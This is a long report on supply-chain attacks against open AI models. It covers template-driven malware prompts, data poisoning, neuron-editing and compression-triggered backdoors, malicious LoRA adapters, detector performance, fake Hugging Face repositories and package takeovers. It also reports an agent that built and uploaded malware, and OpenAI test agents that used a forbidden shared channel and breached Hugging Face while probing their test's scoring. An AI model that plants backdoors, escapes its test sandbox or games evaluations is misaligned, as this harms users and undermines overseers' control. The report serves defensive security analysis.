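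An account called Mir2k uploaded the two models with the hidden program and advertised them as "uncensored". A GGUF file lists its tensors and their positions, and programs such as llama.cpp stop reading after the last tensor. Mir2k added an 11.47-megabyte program after that point, so the models still worked normally. The antivirus engines and pickle scanners that Malspark tried did not flag the files.

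A GGUF loader doesn't run those extra bytes, so the attacker needed the user's help. On 26 November Mir2k changed both templates to make the model start every reply with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. The command would extract the program from the model file on the user's disk and start it. Chatting with the model does not infect the computer, and the user has to run the command themselves, as the Russian technology site iXBT explains in *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of a Japanese news story, wrongly suggests that the malware ran when an application loaded the new template.

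An infection therefore required several steps. The victim had to download the version with the new template and run it in a program that applied the template. The model had to print the command correctly. The victim then had to paste the command into PowerShell on a Windows machine, or let an AI agent with command-line access run it. Someone who downloaded the model before 26 November had the hidden program but not the template that would prompt them to start it.

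If someone ran the program, it could steal passwords from three browsers, record keystrokes, take pictures through the webcam and access cryptocurrency wallets. It also mined the cryptocurrency Monero when the computer was idle.

The other three repositories belonged to an account called timdedid and were identical copies of a small Qwen model, with no hidden program. If the user's message included a common phrase such as "What is", their chat template added a fake system instruction for the model to download and run a script. A chatbot cannot do that, but an agent with command-line access might, especially if its user has turned off command confirmation. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody outside the campaign seems to know what it did.

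The download counts are a poor measure of how many people either campaign harmed. An independent check on 28 November found 2,807 downloads, but one person or automated system can account for several, and most people would probably not run an unexplained command. But the counts also leave out copies hosted elsewhere. Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories, but Faisal reports that a copy of one timdedid model was still available from the public library of Ollama, a popular program for running models at home.

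The scan found five malicious models, but Hugging Face may host more. Faisal writes that it covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files. The checks he describes, for extra data after the last tensor and for suspicious templates, are specific to GGUF. He mentions no test of the other 3,047,079 repositories, many of which also have chat templates, so the result is better read as five out of 226,310. 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a report for the Hong Kong news site HK01, cites a warning from the company Spectrum Security that safetensors models are open to the same template attack, even though their format does not allow extra data at the end.

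Malspark collected its list of repositories on 26 November, the day Mir2k changed the templates. A scan of only the templates one day earlier would have found nothing wrong with either model.

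## Weights and adapters altered to misbehave

An attacker can make a model misbehave by altering only its weights, and the safetensors file format does not prevent this. A scanner that looks for dangerous function calls finds nothing in such a file, because the harm comes from what the model writes. A chatbot might recommend insecure code. An agent, meaning a model connected to tools, might write a command that the surrounding program runs with the user's permissions.

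### How researchers measure a backdoor

Researchers judge a backdoor by two measures. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen behaviour. Clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. Researchers usually measure it by comparing benchmark scores with the original model's, or by counting how often the behaviour appears without the trigger. The attacker needs good results on both, because users would soon complain about a model that misbehaved on one ordinary prompt in ten.

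Ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors because they measure only performance on inputs without the trigger. Testers can't try every possible trigger, since a tokenizer with 100,000 tokens allows a million billion three-token phrases. The trigger may also look normal. *LoRA-Patch* (2026), a study of defences, used backdoors activated by a topic, a plausible phrase, or three separate triggers that had to appear together.

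### Poisoned training data

The most familiar way to create a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker writes examples that pair the trigger with the chosen behaviour, and the model learns to associate the two. The attacker may train and publish the model, or may plant documents on the web for a developer to collect. A developer who trains on those documents releases the model without knowing it has a backdoor.

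In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to make a model write normally until it sees a trigger and then produce gibberish. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

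The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The team measured its effect with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 indicated noticeably degraded text, and with 250 or more documents the trigger caused increases of over 200.

The 250 documents that were enough made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for this model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Larger models train on more data, so if the number needed stays constant, an attacker has more places to plant the same few documents.

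But gibberish is simple to teach and of little use to a thief. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German, but the effect slowly weakened as they continued training it on clean data. No one yet knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a much larger model or a more complicated behaviour.

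The team got a more worrying result when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger phrase was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The model still refused when the prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger.

An attacker who fine-tunes a model may need very few poisoned examples to make it misbehave. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports a July 2026 demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code that would let an outsider run commands on the machine hosting it. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

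### Editing the weights directly

An attacker with a finished model can also edit selected weights directly. The best-known early example is PoisonGPT. In 2023, researchers at the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model, to state a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe a more dangerous edit, called Lazarus, in *Lazare, veni foras*. Each neuron in the model's last feed-forward layer has one set of weights that controls when it activates and another that controls which tokens it makes more likely. Some of these neurons are dormant, meaning that switching them off barely affects the model's predictions. Lazarus rewrites a few dormant neurons so that they activate when the trigger is present, and each one makes the model produce one token of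 the attacker's command. A short command is enough, because it can download and run a longer script.

Zeng and colleagues edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, using 23 example sessions. The model then produced the command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. When they edited six neurons in Qwen3.6-27B, the attack worked 51% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. They call the Qwen model "equally vulnerable", which seems too strong given those figures.

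The attacker also has to know which command format the victim's agent program expects, because formats differ between programs and a program runs a command only if the model writes it in the expected one. When the researchers tried one edited model with a format they had not prepared for, it produced the exact action 40% of the time.

Editing a model's weights directly does not require a large computer. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) took 332 seconds to change about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.78 billion parameters and make the model print a short marker word. The edit did not change the model's most likely next token anywhere in eight ordinary prompts, but that is too few to show that the model behaves normally in general. An edit to the much smaller GPT-2 disturbed its predictions far more. Tanveer did not show that the Phi-2 edit could cause any action outside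 the model.

### Backdoors in the computation graph

Some formats, including ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, store the computation graph, the series of operations that turns an input into an output. An attacker can leave the original weights unchanged and add operations that check for a trigger and replace the normal result when the trigger is present.

*ShadowLogic* (2025) applies the idea to language models in ONNX files. It cites earlier work in which such backdoors survived fine-tuning, which makes sense because fine-tuning usually changes the weights, not the graph. An attacker can also add the operations when a model is exported or compiled, as the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) points out, so a review of the source code would miss them.

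A malicious graph can also expose one user's data to another. Servers often process several users' requests together in a batch to save time. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes graphs that let an attacker read or change the results of another user in the same batch. The researchers built a checker that traces whether data from one request can reach the answer to another, and ran it on 1,680 ONNX files from Hugging Face to show that it could handle real models. Such a checker can prove that a graph keeps users' data separate because each operation has a defined meaning. Nobody can yet prove in a similar way that a set of weights contains no backdoor.

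### Behaviour that appears after compression or adaptation

Compression can bring out behaviour that the full-precision model does not show. It rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values, so many different originals give the same compressed model. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.1, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can use this freedom in three steps:

1. Train a model to misbehave.
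2. Work out how far each weight can move without changing its compressed value.
3. Train the model again within those limits until the full-precision version behaves normally.

The published model behaves normally when tested, but compressing it restores the misbehaviour. Researchers first showed this with simple rounding. GGUF uses more complicated methods, which make the limits in step 2 harder to calculate. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) estimated them from the difference between the original weights and their compressed values, and tested the attack on three language models and nine types of GGUF compression. Compression raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, of inserting chosen content by 85.0 and of refusing harmless instructions by 30.1.

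The person who makes the GGUF file may therefore be honest and still publish a harmful model. A user who repeats the conversion will get a matching file, which proves only that the conversion was faithful. Testing the compressed file itself, instead of relying on results for the original, is a fairly simple remedy because this attack needs no secret phrase in the prompt.

Customising a model can activate a backdoor hidden in it. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, an attack on image models. Its backdoor works only after the victim customises the model with a lightweight method called prompt learning. In one test, the trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time before customisation, the same as in a clean model. After customisation, it succeeded close to 99% of the time on standard image tests. The researchers tried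 six published defences, and two of them classified all six poisoned models as clean.

The BadBone attacker has to guess roughly what the victim will use the model for. In one case where the guess was far off, the trigger still worked, but the customised model was almost useless for its intended task. For language models, *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning itself activates the backdoor.

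### How an adapter changes a model

An adapter is a convenient way to distribute altered weights, because it is small and works with a base model that the user may already trust. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the short dimension that A and B share, and α controls how strongly the adapter affects the model. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and r is 16, then A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16. Together, A and B contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the 16,777,216 in W.

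The product BA is as large as W, so the adapter can change every number in the matrix. The low rank only limits how varied the changes are, since every row of BA is a mixture of the same 16 rows of A. A rank of 16 is enough for a backdoor, and PoisonGPT used an editing method with a rank of one.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) considers an attacker who chooses an adapter's training data, tests the adapter before publishing it and writes its description. A user deciding whether to use the adapter can read all its weights but cannot independently verify how the attacker produced them.

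### Merged and shared adapters

Many users merge an adapter into its base model by calculating W' once and saving it as an ordinary set of weights. The merged model is simpler to run, but there is no longer a separate adapter to inspect or remove. Someone with the exact base model can subtract its weights, W, from W' to recover the change, apart from small rounding errors. Compressing the merged model makes this comparison much harder.

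Because an adapter is an addition, people can also combine several, each with a different skill. In LoRATK, an attack described in the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the attacker trains one adapter that contains the backdoor and can then fuse it with many useful adapters that other people have shared. The fused versions keep the useful skill and the backdoor, so users may choose them for the skill and pass them on.

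An attacker can also poison a particular adapter without its original training data. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes generating a small dataset suited to the adapter's task, using it to train a heavily poisoned version, and merging that version with the clean original to restore normal performance.

Adapters for image models can also carry backdoors. *When LoRA Betrays* (2026) presents an attack in which an adapter works as advertised until the prompt combines a common adjective with a harmless-looking trigger word. The adapter then makes the model produce content the attacker chose. The paper argues that sharing sites such as Civitai generally have no security checks for such backdoors.

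### How well detectors work

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the company's scanner, which tries to recover the trigger from a suspect language model. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. The scanner prompts the model with special tokens from its chat template, which can make it repeat some of those examples, and then tests suspicious phrases from the output. When a phrase is a real trigger, the model gives unusually little attention to the rest of the prompt and its answer becomes much more predictable. Part of the trigger is often enough, so the scanner doesn't need to find the exact phrase.

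*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a high false-positive rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about one time in 18.

The method also depends on the model repeating its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this step on a model whose trigger was a tone of obsession with a fictional series. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. An edit like Lazarus may be even harder for this scanner to detect, because the model never trains on poisoned examples and so has none to memorise.

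Other detectors examine the weights directly. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build one for Lazarus that works without a copy of the original model. *TokenScanner* (2026) looks for backdoors in adapters for image models by checking every token in the vocabulary, and its first guess at the trigger was right 89.4% of the time. Tanveer's scanner, which combines several tests, labelled four of five altered models "backdoored", but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it could not clear any model for use.

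| Detector | Tested on | Altered models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Language models with fixed-output backdoors | 36 of 41 (87.8%) | 0 of 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Language models with edited neurons | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| *TokenScanner* | Adapters for image models | 96.55% | 10.95% |
| Tanveer | 22 language models | 4 of 5 | None as "backdoored", but all 17 as "suspicious" |

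These error rates would make the detector hard to use on a model hub. Suppose 10 models out of 10,000 have a Lazarus backdoor. At the rates Zeng and colleagues report, their detector would find about nine of them and wrongly flag about 970 clean models. Someone would have to investigate nearly 1,000 warnings, and there is no quick way to prove a model is clean.

Comparing a model with its stated original should work better, because fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few groups of weights by a large amount. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that reliable detection requires this comparison. The comparison cannot help if the original is backdoored, and the user has to know which model is the true original.

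Attackers can also design a backdoor to avoid a known detector. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, without running either model. The method failed on eight models whose training had penalised the pattern it looks for. Traces of the trigger remained in their weights, but the method no longer ranked it first overall. This result supports a criticism of Lazarus detection that Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, makes in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He argues that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner can catch an attacker who knows how it works.

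### Whether attackers have used these methods

Researchers made all the backdoored weights described above, and there seems to be no confirmed public case of an attacker distributing such a model. Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in an attack, according to ITPro. The security company AISLE writes in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that this kind of attack has already happened "in the wild", but its example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration.

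The malicious models that people have found work in other ways. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository, `test-lora-weights`, that contained files named as LoRA weights. Opening them ran pickle code that collected information about the computer, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. The harm did not depend on anything a model had learned, and the same is true of the altered chat templates that Malspark found in November.

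The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because few people are looking. GGUF Radar, the tool released after the Malspark scan, checks for hidden programs and suspicious template instructions, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*. Neither check would find a backdoor in the weights. Victims may not report a backdoor, because clean models also write insecure code, and a developer who found a flaw in a model's output would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. Even if a victim did report a backdoored model, it might not qualify for a CVE ID.

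## Fake repositories, hijacked names and breaches of the hub

Attackers are known to use fake repositories, unlike backdoored weights. Several have used fake repositories to get malicious code onto people's computers without access to a genuine model or its owner's account. Breaking into the hub itself is harder, but attackers did so at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Why fake repositories look genuine

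Hugging Face account names are unique, but different accounts can use the same model name. Only one account can be called `openai`, for example, but anyone can publish a model called `privacy-filter`. This makes it easier to typosquat, which means to register a name that people will type by mistake or confuse with a familiar one. An attacker on Python's package index has to change the package name slightly, because it has only one part, while an attacker on Hugging Face can copy the model's name exactly and change only the account.

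A well-known model name under an unfamiliar account is only weak evidence of an attack, because many derivative models are legitimate. Someone still has to inspect the repository's contents to determine whether it is malicious.

Most of what a visitor sees on a repository's page is easy to fake. Anyone can copy the model card, which describes the model and how to run it, along with its links to the real developer's documents. An attacker can also inflate the download and like counts shown on the page by using a script to download the same file repeatedly and hundreds of accounts to like the repository. If these counts push the repository onto the hub's trending list, real users will start to find it.

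Inflated counts also make it hard to tell how much harm an attack did. The original report on the Malspark scan, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), counts downloads as victims in its title, although downloading alone infected nobody.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). An account called Open-OSS then published a repository with the same model name. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malicious code in the repository (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

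Open-OSS had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own PDF. The main difference was in the instructions, which told users to download the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. On a Windows machine, the attack then went as follows:

1. The script ran a dummy model and printed fake training output, so it looked like an ordinary loader.
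2. A function that supposedly checked the files for damage fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window.
3. That command downloaded a second script, which asked for administrator rights and told Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the next download.
4. The final download was an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other private data and sends them to the attacker.

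On Linux and macOS the second step failed without showing an error. `trust_remote_code` did not protect users, because they ran the script themselves instead of loading the model through Transformers. The attacker could change the command on the text-sharing site without touching the repository, so a company that had reviewed the files and pinned the commit could still have received a different payload the next day.

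The infostealer took saved browser logins and cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, selected files, screenshots and data from the chat program Discord. A stolen cookie from an open session may let a thief into an account without a password or a second login step. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the files on Windows to wipe the computer and replace every credential stored on it.

The repository reached first place on the trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. The names of the accounts that liked the repository are strong evidence that the likes were inflated. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads.

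Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on 24 April with names that suggested versions of popular models, including Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All six contained a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same address, and they had been on the hub for 13 days when HiddenLayer found the fake Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer also traced one of the attacker's servers to an earlier campaign that used a misspelled package name on npm, the main index for JavaScript packages, and says the two campaigns may be linked.

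Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer does not identify any victims or estimate how many computers the malware infected. The repository was prominent, so some real users probably ran the script, but the download count is almost useless for estimating how many.

### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

The evidence of real victims is better for a campaign that began in September 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories across seven Hugging Face accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 and aimed them at people who run models on GPU servers. Engineers often use a tiny model to check that a new server works, and for such a test they have little reason to care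 who made the model.

The attack relied on users turning on `trust_remote_code`, which let the malicious Python code run before any weights loaded. The most popular repository, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it if anyone stopped it. The script also removed rival miners. Some versions gave the attacker remote access to the server's command line, so deleting the miner would not necessarily make the server safe.

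Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the accounts after Pluto reported them, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. The attacker later added a script that could break out of a container, the isolated environment companies often run models in, and take over the server hosting it. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but another account still offered a copy.

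The main repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warns that the download count is not the number of infected servers. It found more useful evidence in the attacker's main wallet, which had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. This suggests that real machines were mining for the attacker. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently all in one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator noticed. Nobody has publicly named the cluster's owner, and all nine machines could easily belong to a single company.

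Pluto Security believes the attacker speaks Chinese and was after money. It bases this on comments in the code, the use of Alibaba Cloud servers and the hours when the attacker was active, but it has not identified anyone.

### An AI agent that published malicious models

In November an AI agent published fake models and stole its own passwords while testing them. The agent ran on ARTEX, a tool released in late July 2026 for AI-driven penetration testing, according to TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft*. Penetration testers break into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, but criminals can use the same tools. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. The FBI said attackers had used it since at least August and that it let people with little technical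 skill run several complex operations at once.

On 24 November, a new account uploaded a repository called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` to Hugging Face. It contained code for stealing credentials instead of a working model. The code could run through Python files that needed `trust_remote_code`, through pickle files, or through the chat template. Current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block the pickle and template routes by default. JFrog described the case the same day in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings.

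The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded the model, then uploaded them to one of the attacker's repositories on Hugging Face. Restricting a company's servers to approved sites might not have stopped this, because a server that downloads models needs access to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but blocking uploads.

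Fourteen seconds after the first model appeared, the agent loaded it as a test. The code worked and published the agent's own OpenAI key, database password and list of tasks. The stolen data showed that the agent was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and was also running a phishing server. JFrog is highly confident that the agent built, uploaded and tested the malware, but does not know who was directing the agent.

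The agent next uploaded nine malformed repositories to see how the software for loading tokenizers would react. About five hours after the first upload, the same account, by then renamed, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This repository had no weights, so there were no pickle files for a scanner to flag, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Its code looked for folders and databases that appear to belong to one particular system for running models, so the attacker may have had a specific target.

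Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data from anyone except the agent, so there are no known victims. The case is still worrying because the attack took so little work. The agent went from a first attempt to a more targeted second one in an afternoon, and whoever was directing it may not have needed to know much about models.

### Fake demos that led to malware

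Attackers also use Hugging Face to advertise malware stored elsewhere. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that JFrog found at the end of November 2026. The attackers created 3,501 Spaces (pages where Hugging Face members host demonstration apps) and at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty. The Spaces advertised cheats for the online game Roblox and sent visitors to GitHub, and from there to an outside website. That site displayed instructions to paste a command into Windows, and the command installed an infostealer.

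Here too the attackers faked popularity. Their GitHub accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars, roughly 200 per repository. The attackers created all 3,501 Spaces on a single day, but most of the 175 Hugging Face accounts that owned them dated from the previous year. The age of an account is therefore not a reliable sign that its owner is honest.

JFrog believes the attackers expect their pages to last only a day or two and prepare replacements in advance. Hugging Face has disabled the Spaces, while GitHub was still investigating when TechRadar published its article. The article does not give the number of people who installed the malware.

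### Names that a new owner can claim

A fake repository has to attract new users, but an attacker who takes over an abandoned name also gets the old owner's users, because their code still loads the model by that name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), by two researchers at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how this works on Hugging Face.

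When the owner of a Hugging Face account deletes it, the account name becomes available again. Anyone can register it, create a model with the same name as one of the old ones, and so recreate the full `account/model` address. There are two versions of the attack:

- **The owner deleted the account and its models:** Code that uses the old address fails with a "not found" error. If an attacker registers the name, the code starts working again, but it loads the attacker's model.
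- **The owner moved the models to another account, then deleted the old one:** Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so the code keeps working. If an attacker registers the old name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and the code loads the attacker's version.

The second version is harder to notice. It could happen after one company buys another, moves the acquired company's models to its own account and closes the old one. Users would see no interruption, so they would have no reason to update the address in their code. In the first version, users at least get an error, which gives them a chance to find out that the model has gone.

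The researchers tested the attack on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running models. Its catalogue, Model Garden, lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face, and a green tick marks those Google has verified for deployment. The researchers checked the verified models against the accounts on Hugging Face and found several whose owners' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of these account names and uploaded a model with a payload that connected back to their server. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers got command-line access to its environment.

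They did the same with Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, and gained the permissions of the environment where the model ran. They removed the payload from both models afterwards.

Saraf and Balassiano say the flaw lets attackers run code on "major platforms", which sounds broader than what they showed. On Google's service, they reached a container set aside for one deployment, with limited access to anything else. An attacker could not have used this to take over Vertex AI as a whole. The risk was to customers who deployed an affected model, and it was serious because the container might hold their data and credentials. Those customers had picked the model from a catalogue run by Google or Microsoft, and may never have visited Hugging Face.

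Besides the two cloud services, Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, listed several models with names that an attacker could claim. The researchers then searched GitHub for code that downloads models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names and checked whether each owner still existed. They found thousands of vulnerable projects, including some well-known ones. In some, the model name was a default setting that users might never see. The researchers give no example of an attacker taking over a model's name, so the number of victims is unknown and may be zero.

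After the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and blocking customers from deploying them. This should catch most abandoned names, but it may miss a name that an attacker registers within hours of its deletion, because the account will exist again by the next check.

Saraf and Balassiano also reported the problem to Microsoft and Hugging Face, but describe no changes by either company. In September 2025 they wrote that the risk remained. Hugging Face could remove it by never letting anyone reuse an account name, though names no longer in use would then stay unavailable. Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific commit, which an attacker's new repository would not contain, so the download would fail.

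### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The attack started with a malicious dataset, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*. Datasets on the hub, like models, can come with loading code and configuration files, which Hugging Face's servers process after upload. The attackers exploited two flaws in this process, one involving custom loading code and the other a template in a configuration file. The hub was therefore open to the same kinds of attack as its users.

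Once the attackers could run code on a server, they gained wider access to it, collected credentials and used them to move between internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026) describes these steps in technical detail. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and first tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers.

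The attackers reached some internal databases and the credentials for several services, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reports. Hugging Face said the attackers had not altered any public models, datasets or Spaces, or the software it distributes. At the time of the announcement, it was still investigating whether they had reached partner or customer data.

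Hugging Face did not know at first who was behind the attack or which AI model they had used. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI gave its account on 21 July. The attackers were OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another and the outside world while taking a test of their hacking ability.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Early reports had said they were after the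 test's data.

The breach also exposed Hugging Face's data to other people. HiddenLayer found public repositories containing configuration files from the company's internal systems, credentials for several services, and records of the agents' earlier runs. HiddenLayer did not log in to any system, so it did not establish whether the credentials still worked.

Hugging Face is the only confirmed victim of the break-in, and nobody has reported receiving an altered model. The company itself concluded that its public files were untouched, but users can check part of that conclusion. Anyone who recorded a model's commit identifier before the attack can download that commit again and compare the files with their earlier copy.

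## Compromised packages and flaws in model-serving software

Hugging Face reported that the July intruders had not altered the software it distributes, but running a model also requires many packages (bundles of reusable code) that Hugging Face does not control. Most of these come from PyPI, Python's package index. Most packages need others, called dependencies, which often have dependencies of their own. The installer fetches them all, so one command can install dozens of packages the user has never heard of.

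Software that serves a model to many people needs even more packages. For example, vLLM, which runs language models on a server and answers requests over a network, uses Pillow to open images, and OpenCV and FFmpeg to decode video. These packages run with the same permissions as vLLM, so a flaw in any of them can expose the whole server.

An attacker can take over a good package and publish a malicious version, or exploit a mistake its developers made.

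### Early takeovers of AI packages

In December 2022, an attacker used a duplicate package name to infect computers running PyTorch's nightly build, a test version released every day. The build needed a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch's developers kept on their own index. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and Python's installer installed the PyPI copy instead. People who installed the nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December got malware that sent files from their home folders to the attacker. The stable version of PyTorch was not affected.

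Two years later an attacker broke into the release process of Ultralytics, a popular library for image models. The attacker proposed a change to the project from a branch whose name contained commands, and the project's build system ran them. The attacker then published two releases containing a cryptocurrency miner, and later used a stolen PyPI token to publish two more.

### How attackers took over LiteLLM in March 2026

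LiteLLM lets a program use many language models through one interface. Companies also run it as a gateway for all their AI traffic, so it often has access to keys for several AI services. Users install it about 15 to 20 million times a week.

The attack started with Trivy, a free security tool that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code for known vulnerabilities before each release. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). LiteLLM's build system installed that version automatically.

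In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say that the build system did not pin Trivy to a particular version. It also ran every step in one shared environment, which held permanent credentials for publishing releases. The security scan did not need those credentials, but the malicious Trivy could read them.

The attackers used the stolen PyPI token to upload two releases on 24 March, without changing LiteLLM's source code on GitHub. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. In 1.82.7 the malicious code was in the gateway's main file, so it ran only if a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 added a `.pth` file, which Python processes whenever it starts. Installing that version was therefore enough to trigger the malware, as Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in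 litellm 1.82.8*.

The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and command histories. It encrypted this data and sent it to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers managed together), the malware also read the cluster's stored secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every server.

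The malware was discovered because a bug in it crashed the computer of an engineer at the company FutureSearch. The engineer was using a plugin in the code editor Cursor that installed LiteLLM as a dependency. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malware started a new Python process, which triggered the `.pth` file again and started another. The processes multiplied until the machine crashed. Without this bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

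### How long the releases were available and what they took

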